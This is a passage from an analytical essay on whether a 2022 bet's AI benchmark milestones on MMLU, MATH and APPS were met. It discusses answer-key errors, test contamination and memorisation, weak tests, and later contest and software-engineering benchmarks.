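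Faulty questions explain only some of the low scores. With those questions removed, the best model still got only 76% in chemistry and 77% in law. The models had to answer with a letter straight away, which probably lowered scores most in chemistry, where it helps to calculate first. Some low scores had nothing to do with knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 37% in human sexuality on the full exam and 94% on the sound questions. Faults in 17% of the questions cannot produce a gap that wide, so a refusal to answer or a problem with the format is a more likely cause. Any of these problems can change the result under a rule that lets one subject out of 57 decide it.

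Later models can be checked the same way. Stanford's leaderboard gives a score for each subject, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* records which of about 14,000 questions each of 71 models got right. But if a model passed in all 57 subjects on the original answer key, we would now have to ask why its answers matched the key's errors.

### Did breadth require general understanding?

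In 2020 there were good reasons to think a high score would mean a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that a model would need broad knowledge of the world and expert-level problem-solving to succeed. They had also tried giving a small language model extra training in law. It reached 32.8% after training on about 2,000 extra law questions, and further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised that only to 36.1%. They were unsure whether enlarging existing models would be enough to solve the exam, partly because people have written so little about the more obscure subjects. One reader of the 2022 offer shared this doubt and predicted that AI would not meet the MMLU condition even by 2030.

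GPT-4 achieved its average across the 57 subjects two and a half years after the paper. This showed that training on general text could enable a single general-purpose model to do well on questions in medicine, accounting and moral philosophy, without a separate breakthrough for each. Anyone who had expected language models to stall at GPT-3's level had reason to shorten their timelines.

Inferring general intelligence from high scores across many subjects is less reliable, because the inference is based on experience with people. People have only a few decades to read and forget much of what they read, so a person who could score 80% in 57 subjects would be astonishing, but a language model has read more than anyone could in many lifetimes. According to Epoch AI's *MMLU*, many of the questions require recalling facts, applying definitions or light reasoning, much like ordinary standardised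 tests. Wide reading helps with such questions, and so does the four-option format, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.

The 57 subjects may also be so similar that they amount to fewer than 57 separate tests. Oh repeated the comparisons with random selections of subjects and found the rankings no more stable with all 57 than with 7.

Contamination is harder to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for it in GPT-3 by measuring how well the model could predict the wording of each subject's questions. Memorised questions should have been unusually easy to predict and answered well, but the subjects with the most predictable wording tended to have lower scores. The researchers also noted that most of the questions came from documents or websites that kept the answers on a separate page. These findings are reassuring about GPT-3 but much less so about later models,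 because by then the whole exam and its answer key had been public for years.

Gema and colleagues found weak evidence of memorisation in 2024. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the official answer at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. But 11 of the 18 faulty law questions had more than one right answer, and only two had a wrong official answer. Formal logic was similar. A model that knew the law could often match the official answer on such questions without having seen it. Oh cites other studies in which accuracy dropped substantially when researchers paraphrased the questions, and in which the order of the answers affected the results. Those findings are more troubling, because someone who understands the biology question above should be able to answer it in any wording.

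An exam also leaves out much of what professionals do. Gema and colleagues complain that MMLU's law and accounting questions are based on American rules but don't state this. A practising lawyer has to establish which rules apply, find out what happened, and notice what the client has not mentioned, but an MMLU question supplies the facts and four possible answers, one of which is right.

MMLU is therefore more like the quiz than the job trial in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. The early date of the high scores is better evidence of short timelines than the scores themselves.

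### Does 80% show competence?

Barnett later decided that the 80% threshold was too low. In a comment under the original offer, he noted that guessing earns 25%, not 20% as he had thought, and concluded that 80% "would not even indicate high competency at any given task". A reader replied that 80% still seemed hard for a human, since ordinary people score about 35%.

Correcting for guessing lowers the 80% threshold only to 73%, so guessing is a poor reason to dismiss it. The same correction lowers the crowd workers' score from 34.5% to 13%. By this measure, someone at the threshold knows between five and six times as many answers as the workers. However, the workers had no special training in the subjects, so the comparison shows only that 80% is far above a layperson's score.

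An expert-level MMLU score is closer to professional competence in some subjects than in others. UnifiedQA scored 82.5% in marketing in 2020, when its average was below 50%, but nobody would have called it a competent marketer. In professional medicine, 80% is within seven points of what the top 5% of candidates achieve on the real exam. Barnett's remark is therefore fair for marketing but too harsh for medicine, at least if the candidate is a person. Examiners can assume a good deal that they did not test about a doctor who scores 80%, such as years spent with patients, but they cannot assume the same about a language model.

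### Harder versions

The usual response to saturation is a harder exam, such as MMLU-Pro. According to LLM Stats' *MMLU-Base*, MMLU-Pro offers ten options instead of four, drops trivial questions and concentrates on reasoning. It has more than 12,000 questions in 14 fields, and models scored 16–33% lower on it than on the original. With ten options, guesses are also less likely to be right, so a score of 80% means knowing about 78% of the answers. But Gema and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro inherited some of MMLU's errors.

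Models now score high on MMLU-Pro too. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The 47 that reported an MMLU-Pro score averaged about 83%, with stronger models weighted more heavily. The paper ranks 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely developers use them. MMLU-Pro ranks 57th. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, ranks first. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026) presented it as a response to models that score above 90% on MMLU.

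## What does 90% on the MATH dataset show?

On MATH, a model has to produce the answer itself rather than choose from four options, as it does on MMLU. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school contests, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The best model they tried solved 6.9% of the test problems. In September 2024, more than fifteen months before the bet's first deadline, OpenAI's o1 solved 94.8% of a sample of the test problems. Barnett had decided long before then that the test was easier than he had thought.

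### The problems

MATH covers seven subjects, including algebra, geometry, number theory and probability. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to other problems in its subject. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1. Questions from the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school students, are level 5.

One algebra problem is to find where a line crosses the y-axis, given that it is parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passes through (5, 10). Parallel lines have the same slope, so this line also rises by 4 for every unit to the right. Moving back from x = 5 to x = 0 lowers it by 20, so it crosses the y-axis at 10 − 20 = −10. This is a textbook exercise, but its difficulty level in the dataset is 4.

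A harder problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. Here i is the square root of −1, and the real part of a + bi is a. Adding 1 to both sides gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. If x + 1 = a + bi, then matching the real parts gives a² − b² = 1, and matching the sizes of the two sides gives a² + b² = √2. Adding these equations gives a² = (1 + √2)/2. The solutions have real parts −1 + a and −1 − a, so the product is 1 − a², or (1 − √2)/2. Each step is short, but it helps to notice that finding x is unnecessary.

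A program grades only the final answer, comparing it with the official one and treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, a model reached the correct answer, 8, through a string of false inequalities. Unlike the International Mathematical Olympiad, MATH doesn't ask for proofs.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students for a human comparison. The students had an hour and worked by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, one who was indifferent got 65%, and two who liked it got 70% and 75%. Two with extensive experience in mathematics contests each got 90%. One of them had won three IMO gold medals and lost marks only through small arithmetic errors.

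The bet's 90% threshold is only loosely comparable to the level of a gold medallist. The students had three minutes per problem, and a score of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a long-run accuracy between about 70% and 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that an expert with enough time should get everything right.

### Why no calculators?

Another MATH problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. A contestant can reason that 2^24 equals (2^k)^n whenever k × n = 24, so n must divide 24. The possible values are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7. Someone with a computer could write a short program that tries every n up to 24 and counts the ones that work, without noticing that n must divide 24.

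Hendrycks banned calculators to exclude brute-force solutions. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) banned tools in *MATH-Perturb* for the same reason, after finding that brute-force search could trivially solve many of the problems.

The rule also requires models to do their own arithmetic, which is a separate skill. Minerva, a Google model from 2022, added ten-digit numbers correctly more than 80% of the time, but eighteen-digit numbers only a little over 20% of the time. Models therefore lost some marks under the rule through the kind of slips that made the gold medallist miss two problems.

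### From 7% to 95%

| Date | System | How it answered | Score | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 with extra mathematical training | Final answer only | 6.9% | All 5,000 |
| June 2022 | PaLM | One written solution | 8.8% | All 5,000 |
| June 2022 | Minerva | One written solution | 33.6% | All 5,000 |
| June 2022 | Minerva | Most common answer in 64 solutions | 50.3% | All 5,000 |
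| May 2023 | A version of GPT-4 | Solution that a second model rated best | 78.2% | 500 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specialised in mathematics | One written solution | 80.6% | Unclear |
| May 2024 | The same | Several attempts | 91% | Unclear |
| September 2024 | o1 | One solution after long reasoning | 94.8% | 500 |

The starting score came from GPT-2, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on about five million extra exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 5.2%, but it had none of this training and saw only eight sample problems with their answers.

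Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger raised its MATH score from 5.4% to 6.9%. If that trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models of the same type would not solve it in the foreseeable future, and that progress would take new algorithms.

Fifteen months later, Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion parameters. The extrapolation had required about 10^23 times as many to reach 40%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues made Minerva by continuing to train PaLM on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, processed to keep the formulas intact (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). This raised the score with one solution per problem from 8.8% to 33.6%. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, higher than the largest PaLM.

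Minerva also wrote out its working, after seeing four worked examples. In 2021, writing a solution before answering had lowered GPT-2's score to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in every later step. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that written solutions might help once models became more reliable.

Majority voting then added 17 points. Minerva attempted each problem 64 times and gave the most common answer. If a model is right a third of the time, the correct answer gets about 21 votes. If the 43 wrong attempts are spread over a dozen different answers, none of those is likely to get as many. Voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

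Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would achieve little, since PaLM's score rose only from 1.5% to 8.8% as it grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. But they overestimated how hard further progress would be, because it came from better training text and a majority vote among sampled answers, which were far more modest than the conceptual breakthroughs they had called for.

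OpenAI next improved how it chose among solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark individual steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and used the marks to train a second model to judge each step. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to every problem, and the second model picked the one whose steps were most likely all correct. This method scored 78.2%. General-purpose models without such help still scored far lower. In December 2023, Google's *Gemini* report gave 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and 52.9% for GPT-4.

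Lightman and colleagues needed more training problems, so they trained on 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems and tested on the other 500. Other developers adopted this set of 500, now known as MATH-500. The 78.2% score would not have qualified for the 2022 bet even with a lower threshold, because the training included test problems.

o1 relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In the usual version for mathematics, a program awards one point if the final answer is correct and none otherwise. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes and to try another approach when the current one was failing. Its 94.8% on MATH compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, and both had a single attempt at each problem.

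The first score above 90% probably came from Google. Inspire2Rise, a technology site, reported 91% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specially trained in mathematics, and 80.6% from a single attempt. Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* gave 67.7% for the standard model and noted that the specialised one had both extra training and more computing time to explore solutions, so nobody could tell how much each had contributed. The bet allowed choosing one answer from several attempts, since it required a single attempt only for APPS. It is less clear whether the 91% refers to all 5,000 test problems.

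o1's score is on the 500-problem set, which OpenAI has used for all its models since o1, as a footnote in OpenAI's *simple-evals* explains. The smaller sample hardly matters here. With 500 problems the standard error is about one percentage point, so 94.8% is nearly five standard errors above the threshold.

By January 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard had scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%. The test has 500 problems, so each model solved one more than the next. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

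### An easy test or a capable model?

Minerva's results prompted Barnett to download MATH and read it. Until then, he had relied on what other people, including its creators, said about its difficulty and on the problems that bloggers chose to show. He found that many problems were "plug-and-chug", solved by putting numbers into a standard method, and that some were simple enough for Wolfram Alpha, a website that solves equations. He later estimated that such problems made up about 80% of the dataset. He concluded mainly that the dataset was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and his median date for AGI became only a few years earlier.

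The level-4 problem about the parallel line supports him, as do the results in *HARP* (2024), a collection of contest problems with six levels of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro reportedly scored 86.5% on MATH but solved only 9.6% of HARP's hardest problems. A model could therefore do very well on MATH and still do poorly on problems that strong contestants find hard.

However, Barnett's own estimate implies that scoring 90% requires more than routine skill. A model that solved every routine problem and nothing else would score 80%. It would also have to solve half of the other problems to reach 90%.

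Barnett also thought the old record of 6.9% was misleadingly low, and he was right in substance, since Hendrycks and colleagues had not trained any large model on the five million extra exercises. His stated reason, that they had fine-tuned nothing larger than GPT-2, was wrong. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without those exercises, and it got 5.6%.

One of the bet's readers accepted this point but argued that someone in Barnett's position should therefore shorten their timelines significantly. If a little data cleaning and better prompting could raise scores so much, the reader reasoned, then much of the ability was already latent in language models when Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer. Barnett answered that he had already believed language models could do plug-and-chug problems, so he learned little from seeing one do them. He did revise his views slightly because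 Minerva had solved a few harder problems.

Lewkowycz and colleagues' results give the reader some support. They ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, under the same conditions as Minerva. It scored 19.1% without Minerva's special training, nearly three times the published record. The middle-sized Minerva found the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, or on at least 68% by their estimate after excluding right answers reached by bad reasoning. That model scored 27.6% with one attempt, so it could solve most of the problems some of the time, but not reliably.

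PaLM fits the idea of latent ability less well. It was among the most impressive models of spring 2022, but it scored only 8.8% on MATH even when it wrote out its solutions. The extra training on mathematical text made most of the difference, which suggests that the ability was easy to add rather than already there. This matters nearly as much for timelines as latent ability would. Anyone who expected progress on MATH to require a conceptual breakthrough, as the MATH paper did, overestimated how much the models of 2022 had to improve to become competent at school mathematics.

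The reader also suggested that if MATH was too easy, Barnett could replace it with something that measured what he had thought MATH measured, and the reader would probably bet at the same odds. Barnett declined. He said that he knew of no other good dataset, that he had made the mistake through carelessness, and that he did not want to do the research to find a replacement.

### Reasoning or memory?

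MATH's problems and solutions have been on the internet for years, so a high score could also come from memory. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether Minerva had memorized answers. They took 100 problems it had solved with the most confidence, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems it had solved and found no clear tendency to do better on the originals. The second test was small, but both results suggest that Minerva mostly worked out its answers.

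Some later models did memorise the test. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. Another Qwen model supplied the rest of the problem about 2^24, and the answer, from only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is".

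Wu and colleagues tested whether contest problems are just easy to guess from their openings, using problems published after the model's training. On a set from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and got 2% of the answers. It completed 20% of the questions from the 2024 AIME and none from the 2025 AIME. Only memorization explains this pattern well, since the two exams have the same format.

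Memorisation also distorted research on training methods. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random raised its score on MATH-500, but did little for Llama. When Wu and colleagues switched to randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only rewarding correct answers gave steady improvement.

Huang and colleagues tested stronger models on altered problems. Twelve doctoral students took 279 problems from MATH's hardest level and wrote two new versions of each, both with a new answer. The simple version can be solved with the same method as the original. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a more difficult method.

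One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. Given three neighbours, the middle one presents second in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sometimes worked out that the three had to be neighbours but left out the order and answered 1/12. It answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts.

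| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59% | 52% | 27% |

The middle column shows that the best scores don't come from recalling answers. Without tools, o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, did as well on problems with new answers as on the originals, which came from MATH's hardest level. The last column is harder to interpret because the altered problems are also more difficult, so a good student would lose marks on them too. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes and attributed about 40% to habits carried over from the original problem. If that share held for all its mistakes on the hard versions, these habits would account for about 9 of the 22 points it lost.

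A small open model's MATH score may be weak evidence of its reasoning ability. The leading models that passed 90% in 2024 could really do school contest mathematics, but they still tended to apply familiar methods where they no longer worked.

### The same dispute on harder tests

New exams are a simpler way to rule out memorization, because no model can have trained on questions that did not yet exist. Lightman and colleagues' system, which got 78.2% on MATH-500, solved 53.2% of 84 problems from AMC contests published after GPT-4's training data was collected. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% on the 2025 AIME and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about a year later, scored 88.0%. On HiddenMath-Hard, part of an internal Google collection, the same two models scored 44.3% and 80.5%.

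AIME questions are at MATH's level 5, where Barnett's objection applies least, but they didn't stay hard for models any longer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, note that xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 exam when it was new. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, the weighted average for the 61 models with a reported score on that exam was about 89%, though some used tools.

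People have since made the same argument as Barnett about FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that can take experts days. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's o3-mini could score 32% with tools but did worse on contest problems with proofs than the paper's writer had at about age 15. It suggests this was because a good share of FrontierMath's problems had turned out to need no real ideas. Marro and colleagues report that by December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 40.7% on the main set and 31.3% on the hardest tier.

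The objection that the test was easy may be correct each time, because a model with a vast store of standard methods can solve many hard-looking problems routinely. But in four years, the problems that models can solve routinely grew from part of MATH to part of FrontierMath. A forecaster who attributed each result to an easy test and never changed their timelines would have missed that growth.

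## What does a high score on the APPS programming test show?

APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard, accepted many wrong programs, even though it runs each program on a set of test inputs. That check looks harder to fool than the one in MATH, where a model can get credit for a right answer that it reached by false reasoning. It is unclear whether any system has met the bet's condition of more than 80% on the hardest APPS problems. The evidence of AI's progress in programming contests is much better. In August 2026, an AI system outscored the best human contestant on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO.

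### The problems and the first scores

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,000 problems collected from websites where programmers practise and compete. Half are for training models and half for testing them. Of the 5,000 test problems, 1,000 are introductory, such as counting the vowels in a string. Another 3,000 are at the level of programming job interviews. The bet concerned the remaining 1,000, which are at the level of the leading school and university contests, including the IOI.

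One APPS problem is to count how many substrings, or unbroken runs, of a string of digits are even numbers. The string 1234 has six: 2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234. A run is even whenever its last digit is even, so a program can go through the string once and add up the positions of the even digits, because a digit's position equals the number of runs that end there. For 1234, that gives 2 + 4 = 6. GPT-2, after extra training on code, wrote a program that checks every run separately. The program passed all 18 tests, although it would have to check about 50 million runs on a string of 10,000 digits.

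Such successes were rare in 2021. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.6% of the interview problems and none of the competition problems. The much larger GPT-3 solved 3 problems out of 5,000. About 59% of its programs for the introductory problems had syntax errors and could not run. As with MATH, the researchers thought that solving the benchmark at a reasonable cost might require new algorithms or new kinds of model.

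These scores use strict accuracy, so a program that passes 20 of 21 tests gets no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of tests passed, which gives partial credit. By that measure, GPT-Neo passed about 15% of the tests on introductory problems. Even a small chance of failing each test greatly lowers strict accuracy. If a model's programs had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently, they would pass all 21 tests 81% of the time, barely enough for the bet. At 95% per test, they would pass all 21 only 34% of the time.

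### One attempt or many

The bet also counted only one program per problem. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem each time it tries. It scores 20% with one attempt, but if it writes eight programs and gets credit when any of them passes, it scores 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. If the model instead always solves the same fifth of the problems and never the others, it scores 20% however many programs it writes.

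Real models fall between these extremes. The table shows APPS results for GPT-Neo, Codex (an early OpenAI model for writing code), and a small version of AlphaCode (a 2022 DeepMind system).

| System | Programs written per problem | Programs submitted | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1 | 1 | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Codex | 1 | 1 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
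| Codex | 1,000 | 1 | 22.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Codex | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.0% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| AlphaCode (small) | 5 | 5 | 17.7% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| AlphaCode (small) | 50,000 | 5 | 20.4% | 9.7% | 7.75% |

Codex kept most of the benefit of generating 1,000 programs even when it could submit only one. Contest problems come with a few sample inputs and their correct outputs, so a system can discard any program that fails on these samples before submitting one. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded scores for which someone generates several outputs and selects the best. It is debatable whether that exclusion covers a system that does its own selecting without seeing the hidden tests.

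AlphaCode relied on this kind of selection. For each problem, the full system wrote up to a million programs and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the sample tests (Li, Choi et al., 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). It then ran the survivors on further inputs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. On a set of recent contest problems, each tenfold increase in the number of programs, from 1,000 to a million, raised the score by two to six percentage points, up to 34.2%. Some of AlphaCode's success therefore came from brute-force search, as Deep Blue's did. But search works only if the model sometimes writes a correct program, and AlphaCode did so on problems newer than anything in its training data.

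### Wrong programs that pass

Li and colleagues also checked whether programs that passed the APPS tests were correct. They took 50 problems that a small AlphaCode model had apparently solved, with 10,000 attempts at each, and read one passing program per problem. Thirty of the 50 programs were wrong, and another five gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's time limit.

The cause was a shortage of good tests. Codeforces, one of the contest sites that APPS draws on, cuts off the display of tests longer than about 400 characters, so anyone who copies tests from the site loses the long ones, which are the most likely to expose a slow program. Some APPS problems have only two tests. If the answer to such a problem is yes or no, a program that guesses at random has a 25% chance of passing both tests, and there is a 76% chance that at least one of five such programs passes. With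 21 tests, a single random program would have about one chance in two million of passing them all.

Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed that wrong programs could pass the tests, but thought the problem minor. GPT-Neo passed 12 of the problems that had two tests, eight of them with wrong programs. The researchers reported an error rate under 1% because they divided those eight by the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. AlphaCode's 60% is a share of passes instead. Both calculations are correct. Few wrong programs passed, but a model that solves almost nothing has so few correct passes that the wrong ones outnumber them.

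About a third of the test problems had only two or three tests. Those with two came mainly from the site Kattis, and Hendrycks and colleagues had included them because competition problems were scarce. The shortage of tests therefore probably affected the competition level, which the bet used, the most. The small AlphaCode model's results are consistent with this, since with five unfiltered attempts it appeared to solve a larger share of the competition problems than of the easier interview problems.

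The 60% figure probably does not hold at the bet's threshold of 80%. If it did, the model would have solved only 32% of the problems, and 71% of its wrong programs would have to pass. The reported score is c + (1 − c)w, where c is the share of problems that a model really solves and w is the chance that a wrong program passes. The table assumes that w is 10%.

| Problems really solved | Reported score | Share of passes that are wrong |
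|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15% | 61% |
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 78% | 80% | 3% |

Weak tests more than double the first model's score but hardly affect the last one's. However, w may differ between the two, because a strong model's wrong solutions tend to be nearly right and could pass weak tests more often. Even if half of them passed, a score of 80% would mean that the model had solved 60% of the problems.

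The AlphaCode paper appeared in March 2022, the month before the bet. In a later comment under his and Besiroglu's offer, Barnett listed APPS among his poor predictions because wrong code could pass, and said he had missed this at the time. The flaw makes the milestone easier than it looks, but it matters much more for the scores of 2021 and 2022 than for a score of 80% from one attempt per problem.

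### Has any system scored above 80%?

It is unclear whether anyone has published such a score for the competition-level problems. Researchers still used APPS in 2026, but not always in a form that could settle the bet. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses 300 problems of mixed difficulty. *BeSpec* (2026) also regrades its programs on an extended version of APPS, with over 100 more tests per problem. *ARIADNE* (2026) uses APPS alongside newer collections of contest problems.

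Companies that launch leading models have had other scores to advertise. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairs to real software, became a standard part of these launches after OpenAI released it in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A company that wanted to meet the bet's condition would also have to show that its model had not trained on the test problems. That would be hard, because APPS takes its problems from public websites and comes with more than 230,000 human-written solutions. Even in 2021, nobody had removed APPS solutions from the code that GPT-Neo trained on.

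A forecast tied to a single benchmark therefore depends both on AI becoming good enough and on somebody then running the test by its rules and publishing the result. If the chance of the first is 95% and the chance of the second, given the first, is 40%, the milestone has a 38% chance of being met. The lack of a published score is also weak evidence that AI cannot do the task. With these numbers, someone who was 95% sure that AI could pass should still be 92% sure after finding no published result.

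Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level ...* (2021) asks about coding problems that AI solves on its first try. Early in 2025, the median answer from 139 forecasters was 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2025 to 2029. That now looks slow, which may be partly because some forecasters expected developers to lose interest in the test. Forecasters who expect this can reasonably give a later date than the one on which they expect AI to have the skill.

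### From the middle of the field to first place

Newer benchmarks avoid most of the faults in APPS. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from recent contests, so researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. *CodeElo* (2025) addresses two further weaknesses of copied problems: most contest sites keep their test cases secret, and a program's speed depends on the machine that runs it. It gives models ratings comparable with those of human contestants on Codeforces.

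Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. In the standard chess formula, a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about 10 to 1. Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1238, based on ten Codeforces contests in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated taking part live, allowed ten submissions per problem, and had Codeforces grade the programs on its own tests. On average, 54% of participants did better than AlphaCode. But its rating was higher than that of 72% of recently active users, perhaps because strong contestants enter more often.

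The IOI is a much harder contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes systems built by giving Nvidia's Nemotron models extra training on 22,000 contest problems. On the 2025 IOI problems, the smaller model scored 130 points before this training and 291 after. A procedure called GenCorrect then had the model write varied solutions, evaluate them and refine them over several rounds. This raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. A larger model reached 502.

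The developers prepared a version of the larger model for the 2026 contest and ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and a gold medal required 361.12. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and regions took part, and that the winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27.

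Because the problems were new, the system cannot have memorised their solutions. But this was a single contest, and the IOI gives partial credit, so 535 points out of 600 does not mean 89% strict accuracy. GenCorrect also makes repeated attempts, whereas the bet allowed one program per problem. The special preparation lowers the likelihood ratio further. Progress was still strikingly fast, as AI went from the middle of the field in ordinary online contests to first place on an IOI problem set in less than five years.

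### From contests to software work

Programming is especially important in arguments for short timelines because AI researchers do most of their work through code. An AI that programs well can help build a better AI, unlike a chess program such as Deep Blue. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes this argument (SWE is short for software engineering). It predicted faster AI progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. The person who raised the alarm in 2022 also worried about AI's skill at software engineering.

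Contest results support this argument only to the extent that contest problems resemble the work. Li and colleagues give a typical problem, of medium difficulty on Codeforces. The solver is given two strings of letters and must decide whether someone typing the first could produce the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The solver can compare the strings from the end. If the letters match, the solver moves back one place in both strings. If they differ, Backspace must replace the letter in the first string, which also deletes the letter before it, so the solver moves back two places in that string. For the strings "ababa" and "ba", both letters of the second string match, so the answer is yes.

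AlphaCode found this method, but the problem statement had already specified what Backspace does when there is nothing to delete, how long the strings can be, and how to print the answer. Contest statements are so explicit that they test programming techniques much better than they test understanding of human intent. Hendrycks and colleagues expected a high score on APPS to show that a model had both abilities.

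A software engineer may instead start with a complaint, such as that a tool called pyreverse ignores Python's type hints (notes about what kind of data each variable holds). The engineer has to find the relevant files, decide how much to change and avoid breaking anything else. This complaint is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each taken from a problem that somebody reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the old code, and its change must pass hidden tests that check both the repair and features that already worked.

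Scores on SWE-bench Verified showed that AI could do far more than solve contest problems. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were limiting the score, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The tests for the pyreverse task required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked whether three had been fixed.

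Unlike APPS, which accepted wrong programs, SWE-bench Verified often rejected correct ones. About 82 of its tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that did exactly what the issue reports requested, with no other information, would therefore probably score little more than 84%.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination to be rarer and less severe. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

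### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even code that passes good tests may not meet a software project's needs, because its maintainers also have to read the code and build on it for years. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge an AI's change, meaning accept it into the project. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers the quality of any tests the AI adds, whether it changed only what it needed to, and whether the code follows the project's style.

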